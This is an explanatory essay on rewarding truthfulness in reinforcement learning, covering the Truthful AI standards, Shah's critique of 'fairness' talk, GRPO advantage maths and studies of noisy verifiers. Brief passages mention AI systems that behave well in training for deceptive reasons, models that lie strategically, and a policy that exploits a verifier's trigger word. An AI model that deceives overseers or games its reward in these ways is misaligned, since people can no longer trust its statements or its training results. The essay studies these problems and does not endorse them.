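# Should an AI system be rewarded for a false statement when the evidence at the time made it look true?

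## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in several stages. One stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A developer who wants a truthful model can make the score depend on whether the answer is true. But some answers will turn out to be false even though all the evidence available to the model suggested they were true. Giving such an answer a low score penalizes sound reasoning, while giving it a high score rewards a falsehood. This problem came up in a 2021 proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, and one alignment researcher agreed with the proposal's conclusion but rejected the reason it gave.

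Suppose a model answers factual questions from sources. It earns +1 for a true statement, −3 for a false one and 0 for "I don't know". Some questions are in a strong class, where the evidence is good, such as two reference works that agree on the year a bridge opened. The model's statements in this class are true 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, both works copied the same misprint from an older book. The remaining questions are in a weak class, where the only source is a single undated web page and the model's statements are true 60% of the time. The model can distinguish strong questions from weak ones, but within a class it cannot distinguish true cases from false ones, because a misprinted year looks exactly like a correct one.

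A statement in the strong class earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 points on average, and one in the weak class earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. A model therefore gets the highest average score by answering the strong questions and saying "I don't know" to the weak ones. The two options have the same average score when a statement has a 75 per cent chance of being true.

The difficult cases are the 10 misprints. A model that answers all 100 strong questions does as well as anyone could with those sources, but it loses 3 points for each misprint.

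### The definitions in *Truthful AI*

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues asked what standard of truthfulness society should hold AI systems to, who should check it, and how developers could build systems that meet it. They were thinking of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and its successors. Most of the eight authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

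Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful to the degree that what it states is true, whatever it believes. They call it honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded therefore states only what is true. A model that reads two agreeing reference works, believes them and repeats the misprinted year is honest but not undeluded, so it falls short of being truthful. Evans and colleagues say it is unclear whether present-day systems have beliefs at all, which is one reason they prefer standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty.

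They also use "truthfulness" in a narrow sense, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods. This standard does not depend on why the system made a statement or how a particular listener reacts, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, be open about the limits of its knowledge, and be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

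A system that never states anything is perfectly truthful and honest by these definitions, but useless. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to increase both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state a given truth if asked. The +1 in the bridge example serves the second aim. Without it, a model could do no better than to answer "I don't know" to everything.

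The simplest standard would forbid all falsehoods. Evans and colleagues modify it twice, because two parties may be ignorant of the truth.

Society at large, including whoever checks that AI systems keep to the standard, does not always know what is false. The standard therefore has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, which the paper calls suspected falsehoods. It gives no general figure for "unacceptably", since the threshold should vary with the context and change as AI improves. In some contexts, a statement that is more likely true than not could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested much more confidence than was justified.

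An AI system cannot always know whether its statements are true. Evans and colleagues would therefore penalise a suspected falsehood only if it is negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a system could have recognised this depends on the information it had, what contemporary AI can understand, and the epistemic standards of the field. Their full term is "negligent suspected-falsehood", which they shorten to "negligent falsehood" because the full term is cumbersome and the aim is to reduce actual falsehoods.

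The shortened name hides the fact that these statements can be true, which matters for rewards. Suppose the line for the bridge questions is a 25 per cent chance of falsity, above which "I don't know" earns more than a statement. A judge who has only the same undated web page as the model will label all 100 flat statements in the weak class suspected falsehoods, although 60 of them are true. If the model could have recognised how weak its evidence was, all 100 are negligent. The 60 true ones are lucky truths, meaning true statements made without adequate evidence.

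The misprints in the strong class are the reverse case. A judge who later finds the opening notice in a newspaper archive knows that the year is wrong. The model had no such archive, and nothing in its two reference works revealed the error. The falsehood is therefore excusable rather than negligent. An excusable falsehood is a false statement that the evidence available at the time made look true.

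The paper is mainly concerned with lies, not excusable falsehoods. It defines a lie, without reference to intention, as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation towards making it true. A sales system that has learned to say whatever closes the sale would tell lies in this sense, whether or not it believes them. The negligence standard forbids every falsehood that a system could have recognised, whatever the motive, and so is supposed to catch such lies without requiring proof of what went on inside the system. It is not meant to catch a copied misprint, which benefits nobody, and would not do so.

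### Why a penalty "would not be fair"

Evans and colleagues briefly defend the excuse on grounds of fairness. They argue that penalising a system "would not be fair" if all information pointed towards its statement being true when it made it. They add that if contemporary AI is not sophisticated enough to recognise some statements as potential falsehoods, penalising it for those "may be unfair".

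Missing information and insufficient ability are different excuses, and the paper states the second more cautiously. Missing information excuses the model that copied the misprint, because no reader of those two reference works could have done better, however clever. Insufficient ability would be the excuse if one of the works also mentioned, forty pages on, that the engineer who attended the bridge's opening died in a year before the printed date of the opening. A careful historian would catch the contradiction, but no current AI system would. The next generation of systems may catch it, and the same statement from one of them would then be negligent, which fits the hope expressed in the paper that standards will rise over time.

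The meaning of "penalise" also matters. *Truthful AI* is mostly about governance. It discusses formal sanctions set by law and informal ones that follow from social norms, and how to divide responsibility for a falsehood among the developer who built the system, the principal who instructed it, and others. It is normal to ask whether a regulator's fine on a company is fair, because people generally object to punishing someone for what no one could have prevented. A negative reward in training is a different kind of penalty, and the fairness argument does not obviously apply to it.

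### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the passage in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. He read it as a claim about training, and he wished that people in the field would stop talking about what is "fair" to expect of AI systems. He thought they should focus on what the system does, because the connotations of "fair" often work against the goal.

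Shah's evidence was anecdotal. At least twice, he had described to an AI safety researcher a story in which an AI system fails, and was told that this "isn't fair to the AI system" because the system lacked the information it needed to decide correctly. The researchers replied as if unfairness could keep the story from coming true. His main illustration is a system that could have learned either of two objectives that lead to the same behaviour on all the training data. Expecting it to learn the right one is "unfair" in the sense that nothing in the data distinguishes them, but a system that learns the wrong one may still cause a catastrophe. When Shah pointed this out, both researchers agreed. He thought a habit of being fair to the AI system had briefly led them astray, not that they had failed to understand the point.

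Shah accepted fairness as a reasonable topic in one case, when the question is whether AI systems are moral patients (beings whose interests count morally for their own sake) and how people should treat them if they are. Someone who thinks a training penalty could harm such a system would have a reason to oppose undeserved penalties regardless of their effect on behaviour. Shah's objection does not address this reason, and neither does the rest of the argument about rewards, which concerns the behaviour that training produces.

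A commenter suggested, more charitably, that "fair" may reflect a suspicion that the problem exists only because the story gives the AI and the humans unrealistically few options. On this reading, the failure would not occur if the system could ask questions and people made reasonable preparations to give it the obviously relevant facts. The suggestion has some force in the bridge example, where the model can only state a year or decline. If it could request the newspaper archive, some of the 10 misprints would be discovered, but not those where the archive has burned or the newspaper also printed the wrong year.

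Shah answered that this was possible, but that in at least one of his two cases the other person withdrew the complaint after hearing the argument, which someone with a real point about restricted options would have had less reason to do. Both cases, as he remembered them, concerned systems that learn an unintended goal and behave well in training for deceptive reasons. A further reply granted that the charitable reading does not fit the passage in *Truthful AI*, and raised a separate worry that punishing only negligence may encourage a system to lie when it thinks people underestimate what it knows.

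### The same verdict on other grounds

Shah said he happened to agree with the paper's conclusion. He restated the reasons for it in terms of training, making one claim for each ground of excuse.

He claims that when information is missing, a positive reward suits the false statement better than a negative one. If all the information pointed towards the statement being true, the system appears to be behaving as the desired algorithm would. In the bridge example, that algorithm is something like "state the year that the sources support, and decline when they support none well enough", and it would also repeat the misprint. A developer who wants this algorithm and sees its typical output should reinforce whatever produced that output.

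For insufficient ability, the claim is that a negative reward "may just add noise to the gradient" without making the system more truthful.

To assess either claim one needs a few terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its output; for a language model, it is the probability that the model gives to each possible text in response to a prompt. A reward is the number that a grader attaches to an output. It enters a calculation that changes the model's parameters, the many numerical settings that determine its behaviour, and need not involve anything like blame. The policy gradient is the average direction in which training changes those parameters so that higher-reward outputs become more likely. In its standard form,

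$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here J is the average reward, θ stands for the parameters, x is a prompt, y is an output, and π is the probability that the model gives to y when it receives x. The last factor, beginning with the second ∇, is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. R is the reward for y, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of other outputs to the same prompt. The difference R − b is the advantage. The update makes y more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction makes the update stronger. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over prompts and outputs. Training can only estimate this average from a limited batch of samples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. This variation, called gradient noise, averages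 to zero, so it makes training slower and less steady without changing the expected direction of the update.

Suppose that on one strong question the model states the year half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. If the year is correct, the average reward on that question is 0.5. With this average as the baseline, the statement has an advantage of +0.5 and "I don't know" has one of −0.5, so the update favours stating the year. If the year is a misprint, the average is −1.5. The statement then has an advantage of −1.5 and "I don't know" has one of +1.5, so the update favours "I don't know", three times as strongly. Because the evidence looks alike across the class, an update on one question tends to change the model's behaviour on the others too.

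The baseline also shows how the paper's verdict differs from Shah's. Evans and colleagues conclude only that the system should not be penalised. If the grader excuses the misprint and gives 0 instead of −3, both of the model's options earn 0 on that question, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. If the grader gives +1, as it would for a true statement, the advantage is +0.5, and the update strengthens the habit of stating the year just as much as it would after a correct date. Shah's first claim supports giving +1, which fairness alone does not require.

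The word "appears" matters in that claim because a grader who looks at one statement sees only that it matches what the desired algorithm would have produced. Other algorithms might have produced the same statement, such as one that repeats the first year in the first source. Shah's own story about two objectives that no training data can distinguish shows how misleading such a match can be. Rewarding such statements is right on average only if most of them come from the algorithm the developer wants.

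He hedged his second claim with "may", and someone could test it. An objection based on fairness would rule out the penalty whatever its effect on the model, but Shah's objection depends on how training works. If penalising falsehoods that a model cannot yet recognise made it more truthful, for instance by teaching it to notice the engineer's date of death, he would have a reason to penalise them, and complaints about unfairness would give him no reason to stop.

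### Outcome, evidence and belief

Much of the disagreement arises because a reward for truthfulness can depend on any of several things, which coincide in easy cases. An outcome-based reward depends on whether the statement was true, as the +1 and −3 in the bridge example do. An evidence-based reward depends on how well the evidence available at the time supported the statement. A belief-based reward depends on whether the statement matches what the system believes. For flat statements in the example, with 75 per cent as the threshold for adequate support, the results are as follows.

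| Statement | Outcome-based reward | Evidence-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong class, true (90 in 100) | positive | positive | positive if the system believes it |
| Strong class, false (10 in 100): excusable falsehood | negative | positive | positive if the system believes it |
| Weak class, true (60 in 100): lucky truth | positive | negative | positive if the system believes it |
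| Weak class, false (40 in 100): negligent falsehood | negative | negative | positive if the system believes it |

The belief column varies little because it depends on neither the bridge nor the books. A system that handles its evidence badly can make a statement that matches its belief but contradicts its evidence, as when a model misreads a clearly printed 1894 as 1849 and states 1849 in good faith. The reverse happens when a model repeats a well-supported year that it has some private reason to think is wrong.

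Each rule also requires the grader to know different things. A grader who rewards outcomes must know the truth, which for the misprints means having the newspaper archive that the model lacked. A grader who rewards evidence needs a record of what the model could see and a view on how strongly it supported the statement, but not the archive. A grader who rewards belief needs a way to find out what the model believes, and Evans and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this for an arbitrary system.

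Their own proposal combines two of the rules. They define truthfulness by outcome, but the standard they would enforce is close to an evidence-based one with an allowance for ability. They chose it in the hope that fewer negligent statements will mean fewer false ones. Shah's claim about the desired algorithm is likewise an argument for rewarding evidence over outcome. In his claim about noise, he predicts what happens to a developer who rewards outcomes anyway, as is common when a grader has an answer key and little else.

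## Does a penalty for an unrecognisable falsehood only add noise to the gradient?

In the bridge example, the penalty does more than add noise. The penalty for a single misprint is mostly noise, because nothing the model could see distinguished that question from the rest of its class. But the average penalty is larger where the evidence is weaker, and a policy gradient follows averages. Shah's claim is exactly right only when every output the model might have given would receive the same penalty. A common training algorithm can also discard much of the information in the penalties.

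### What the average penalty carries

Statements average 0.6 points in the strong class and −0.6 in the weak class, but single rewards vary widely around those averages. The two possible rewards are 4 points apart, so the variance is 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.44 in the strong class and 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.84 in the weak class. The model has to learn the 1.2-point difference between the averages from these noisy rewards.

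The law of total variance separates luck from signal. If half the questions are strong and half are weak, and C is the class of a question, then for statements

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid C)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]\right)=2.64+0.36=3.$$

The 2.64, which is the average of 1.44 and 3.84, comes from chance within a class, such as whether these two reference works happened to copy a misprint. The 0.36 comes from the difference in evidence between the classes. So 88% of the variance in reward is due to chance, and to that extent Shah is right about the noise. The remaining 12% pushes the model in a consistent direction.

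A model with one adjustable number θ for each class shows the effect on training. It states the year with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The factor ∇ log π in the policy gradient is 1 − q when the model states the year and −q when it declines. The expected change in θ is proportional to q(1 − q) times the average reward for stating the year. If the model starts at q = 0.5, this product is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 in the strong class and −0.15 in the weak class.

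In the strong class, true statements contribute +0.225 to the push and penalties contribute −0.075. In the weak class, true statements contribute +0.15 and penalties −0.30. The penalties total four times as much in the weak class because it has four times as many falsehoods. Without the penalties, both pushes would be upward, and the model would learn to answer everything.

### Three replacements for the penalty

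A developer who dislikes penalising misprints has several ways to stop. They differ in what they do to the averages.

One is to give every statement the average of its class: 0.6 for any statement in the strong class, true or false, and −0.6 for any in the weak class. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The model cannot see which strong questions contain misprints, so once the prompt x is fixed, its choice of output y is independent of whether the year is right. The reward can then be averaged over that luck before it enters the gradient:

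$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The inner expectation is the class average when y is a statement and 0 when y is "I don't know". Replacing the original rewards with class averages changes only the variance of the update. For the small model at q = 0.5 with no baseline, the variance of a single update falls from 0.2025 to 0.0225 in the strong class and from 0.5025 to 0.0225 in the weak class. To reduce the standard error to half the size of the expected update, a developer would need about 36 strong questions or 89 weak ones under the original rewards, and 4 of either under class averages.

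This is a form of evidence-based reward, so the misprint gets the positive score that Shah recommended. But someone has to estimate the averages, usually by checking statements against the truth. An average from 100 checked statements has a standard error of 0.12 in the strong class and about 0.2 in the weak class. The developer still has to average out the luck, but does so before training instead of during it.

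Another replacement is to score every excusable falsehood +1, as if it had been true. The result depends on how the grader understands "the evidence made it look true". A grader who takes this to mean "more likely true than false" will accept evidence that makes a statement 60% likely, and will therefore excuse the 40 falsehoods in the weak class along with the 10 misprints. Every statement in both classes then earns +1, so the model has no reason to decline anything.

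A stricter grader could excuse falsehoods only where the evidence passed the 75% threshold. The strong class would then average 1, the weak class would stay at −0.6, and the model would behave correctly in both. But this grader would have to sort questions by strength of evidence, which the outcome-based penalty doesn't require. If it wrongly excused a fraction e of the weak class's falsehoods, statements in that class would average −0.6 + 1.6e, which is positive once e exceeds 37.5%.

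The replacement that looks most cautious is to score falsehoods 0. Statements then average 0.9 in the strong class and 0.6 in the weak class, so the model again answers everything. If a true statement scores 1, a false one −L and declining 0, making a statement scores better on average than declining when its chance of being true exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 75% when L = 3 and 0% when L = 0.

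| Treatment of falsehoods | Average, strong class | Average, weak class | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 for each | 0.6 | −0.6 | State strong, decline weak |
| Class average for every statement | 0.6 | −0.6 | The same, with far less noise |
| +1 for each that looked more likely true than false | 1 | 1 | State everything |
| +1 above the 75% line, −3 below it | 1 | −0.6 | State strong, decline weak |
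| 0 for each | 0.9 | 0.6 | State everything |

### When a penalty is pure noise

A reward that does not depend on the output leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The model's probabilities over all possible outputs to a prompt sum to 1, so they cannot all rise at once, and the model's average of ∇ log π is zero. If a grader subtracts the same amount c from the reward for every output to a prompt, the expected gradient changes by −c times that average, which is zero. The subtraction only adds variance, and lowering the baseline by c removes it.

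Suppose the developer requires the model to give a year, and the only year it would ever give is the one in its two sources. If that year is a misprint, every answer is false and loses 3 points, however the model words it. Shah's claim is correct in this case, because the penalty only adds noise. If the model can instead say "I don't know", the penalty applies to the false year but not to that answer.

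Shah's claim was about a system that "cannot recognize the statement as a potential falsehood", which could describe two kinds of ignorance. The model in the bridge example can tell strong questions from weak ones, but not which of its statements within each class are false. A less able model might not distinguish the classes at all. With equal numbers of strong and weak questions, its statements would be true 75% of the time and earn 0 on average, so training would not push it towards either stating or declining. With 80 strong questions to every 20 weak ones, its statements would be true 84% of the time and earn 0.36 on average, so it would learn to answer every question, including the weak ones. The penalties still affect how readily this model answers overall, but they cannot make it more selective than its ability to tell questions apart allows.

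Shah's claim is strongest at that limit. As long as misprints look identical to correct dates, no number of penalties will teach the model to state the 90 correct years and decline to state the 10 wrong ones. A penalty might still teach the model to detect a difference it now misses, if its inputs contain one.

### What happens in a group-relative update

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes GRPO with automatically checked rewards as the basis of most open reasoning models. The standard version subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline, from each reward and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

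In a group of eight answers to one bridge question, six state the year and two say "I don't know". All six give the same year, so they are right or wrong together. If the year is right, the group's mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, so each statement has an advantage of +0.25 and each "I don't know" has −0.75. If the year is a misprint, the mean is −18/8 = −2.25, so each statement has an advantage of −0.75 and each "I don't know" has +2.25.

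Averaged over the strong class, the advantage of a statement is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.15. In the weak class it is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15. After the mean is subtracted, training therefore still reinforces strong-class statements and discourages weak-class ones on average, as it should. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. With K independent answers, subtracting the group mean multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K and does not change its direction.

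Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size. When the year is right, the group's rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the advantage of a statement is 0.25/0.43 = +0.58. When the year is wrong, the rewards are six −3s and two 0s, with a standard deviation of about 1.30, so the advantage is −0.75/1.30 = −0.58. The penalty is three times the size of the reward, but the standard deviation is also three times as large. A penalty of −30 or −0.3 would give the same −0.58.

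When the pushes in both directions are equal, the more frequent outcome determines whether the model learns to make a statement. A statement now has an average advantage of 0.58 × (0.9 − 0.1) = +0.46 in the strong class and 0.58 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.12 in the weak class. The threshold for stating a year has moved from 75% to 50%, so the model learns to answer the weak questions too. A penalty of −3, chosen to make the model decline those questions, would have no effect.

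Using class averages avoids this problem. Every statement in a weak group receives −0.6 whether or not the year is right, so its advantage after the division is always −0.58. In a strong group, it is always +0.58. The division caused the problem by rescaling lucky and unlucky groups separately before training could average over them. When the reward already contains the average, the division preserves the sign.

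A different problem arises when all eight answers in a group state the year. Every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the question produces no update, whether the year is right or wrong. A model that states the year 95% of the time will produce such a group on about two questions in three, since 0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66. This does little harm in the strong class, but in the weak class it makes overclaiming harder to correct, because the more consistently the model overclaims, the less often GRPO has an "I don't know" to compare with a stated year. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

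### Evidence that the division causes overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) is the closest experimental match to this calculation. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict events that involve chance. The models had to state a probability and could not decline to answer. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model earns the highest average reward by stating honest probabilities.

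Their first experiment used a toy model and 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and the model could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Under standard GRPO, it answered 99% wherever the true rate was above one half and 1% wherever it was below. The bridge calculation has the same 50% threshold for a similar reason. Once a model leans towards "yes", its rewards are more spread out in the groups where the answer turns out to be "no". Those groups penalise overconfidence, and dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty more than it shrinks the reward for confidence in the "yes" groups.

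Bereket and Leskovec then removed only the division by the group's standard deviation and kept the subtraction of the mean. The calibration error, meaning the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Two other algorithms without that division, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models. Accuracy, measured by whether the prediction fell on the right side of one half, was 75% under all four methods, so it did not reveal the difference in calibration.

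The result also held for a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec used published laboratory data to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. On genes held out from training, calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, and accuracy was again nearly the same.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a later paper on training agents to forecast events, also keeps the subtraction and drops the division. According to its analysis, when there are several possible outcomes, the division can flatten the model's probabilities or move them from one outcome to another, as well as make the model overconfident. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a group has two samples and the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their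 rewards. So whether a penalty's size has any effect on the model depends on whether the training code includes this division, which many developers would regard as a detail.

### What noisy rewards cost in practice

Noise can make training slow or unstable even when the average gradient still points the right way. Most experiments on this question use maths and programming tasks, where a verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong, makes mistakes. They are relevant to excusable falsehoods because an outcome-based grader can be treated as an imperfect judge of whether the evidence supported a statement. It rejects the 10% of well-supported statements that are false because of misprints and accepts the 60% of badly supported ones that are true by luck.

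Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such mistakes only slow learning or also change where it ends. They summarise a verifier by Youden's index,

$$J = 1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}.$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. Their mathematical model treats the possible answers to a prompt as competitors for probability. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, its simplest form is

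$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and noise only slows this down. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, training eliminates the correct answers.

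By this measure, the outcome-based grader in the bridge example has J = 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 when used to assess evidence. If a prompt offered two candidate years, one from the agreeing reference works and one from the lone web page, the grader would reward the first more often, and the model would learn to prefer it. The index does not show when to decline to answer, because that depends on the size of the penalty as well as its frequency.

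To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They used each problem's tests to determine the correct verdict, then flipped it at random at chosen rates. They trained with standard GRPO for 1,410 steps, using eight answers per problem, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

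| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning is less well supported, because the noisy runs had not caught up when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell from 1,410 steps where the runs would have ended.

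In the two rows with J = 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of incorrect ones. In the bridge example, penalising a misprint corresponds to rejecting something good, and rewarding a lucky truth corresponds to accepting something bad. If the pattern carries over, a developer concerned about noise should worry more about the lucky truths. It may not carry over, since which error does more harm depends partly on the stage of training. When few answers earn a reward, σ is small, and with the untrained model's 12.8%, the equation predicts early progress about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. Late in training, the same theory predicts faster progress when the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

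Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for the noise, assuming that a verifier accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate and rejects right ones at another. The backward correction changes the reward. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer receives a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one receives (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

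The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight for each verdict. If the rate is 20%, an accepted answer gets +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, because its acceptances and wrongful rejections cancel. An incorrect answer that is accepted 10% of the time averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so only incorrect answers are consistently pushed in one direction. Both corrections must skip the division by the group's standard deviation, which would erase them just as it erases the size of the bridge penalty.

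With artificial noise at these rates, both corrections brought maths models close to the results of training with a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues then tested real errors. A rule-based checker often rejects correct answers that come in an unexpected format, so they had a small language model recheck a random 10% of its rejections. In one condition, they rewarded the rejected answers that the model judged correct. In another, they also used the rechecks to estimate the false-negative rate and applied the forward correction. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks.

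| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Pardoning individual answers lowered the scores of three of the four models. But using the same appeals to correct the average raised all four models' scores above those they got with the uncorrected checker. The second opinions came from a model that makes mistakes, and it probably pardoned some wrong answers.

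### Luck that the model cannot influence, and errors it can

These results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are random. In a further test, Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate at 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. J was positive in both cases, so the simple theory predicts slower learning. Instead, uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections reached 31.2 and 31.9.

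Noise also damaged skills outside the task. After training on maths with noisy, uncorrected rewards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of school science questions. Training on clean rewards left its score unchanged. So "just noise" can do a lot of harm, and Shah's claim is, if anything, too mild.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the question or answer other than whether the answer is correct, and random otherwise. In one experiment they describe, a verifier always approved answers containing the word "python", so the model learned to use the word constantly, and the model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Unlike a trigger word, a misprint that looks like any other date has no feature that a policy could learn to produce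 or avoid.

Misprints, like the milder cases, affect a whole group of answers at once, because when both reference works are wrong, every answer that repeats them is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study reversed the rewards for 40% of its maths questions, group by group, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Another study found that reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. A 10% rate of misprints would therefore probably be tolerable, but this is not guaranteed, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. A KL penalty, an added term that holds a model close to its starting point, can also turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of performance.

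### Training on nothing but noise

If a reward is unrelated to the answer, the expected policy gradient is zero and training should achieve nothing. But in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

One explanation is clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. It removes the incentive to raise a word's probability further once that probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. At 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a word at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it. Random rewards could therefore reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. Their effect averages to zero under the plain policy gradient,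 but safeguards used in real training, such as clipping, can change that.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) combines this explanation with contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test problems before. It argues that random rewards helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers, since the same training produced no meaningful gain on an uncontaminated set of ten-step calculations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the disagreement, including experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse. The training questions also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math improved when the random rewards came with maths prompts, but with general chat prompts it barely changed on one maths test and declined on another.

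The cause is still in dispute. Even a penalty with no average effect may change the model, usually by strengthening habits it already had. In the bridge example, if the model's habit is to state a year, pure noise could make it state years more often.

### Taking the luck out

A developer who can identify luck after the fact may be able to subtract it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes this as separating skill from luck. An ordinary baseline uses only what was known when the model acted, but the paper's baseline also uses information from later events, so that an action gets no credit for luck that would have come anyway. The later information must reveal nothing about which action the model took, because otherwise the baseline could subtract the action's own effect and bias the update.

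In the bridge example, the later information is whether the year was a misprint. The baseline can use this because the misprint was in the books before the model chose. For the small model at q = 0.5, the baseline becomes +0.5 when the year is right and −1.5 when it is wrong. The variance of a single update falls from 0.2025 to 0.09 in the strong class and from 0.5025 to 0.24 in the weak class, while the average push stays at +0.15 and −0.15. The group mean in GRPO has much the same effect without anything extra, because any misprint is the same for all eight answers.

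More than 40% of the variance remains, because a misprint lowers the reward only if the model states the year. A baseline can remove only luck that affects every option equally, such as a grader's bad mood, so it leaves the risk that comes with stating the year, which the model has to learn about. Replacing each reward with its class average, and then subtracting the average over the model's two options, would bring the variance for the small model to zero. This requires knowing the class averages, and hindsight about one question isn't enough to work them out.

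The restriction on baselines also explains the problem with excusing falsehoods by scoring them 0. This is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of −3 when the model states something false and 0 otherwise. Such a baseline depends on what the model did, since a model that declines to answer can never trigger it. It removes the effect of the misprint's bad luck from the score, but it also removes the penalty for taking the risk of answering.

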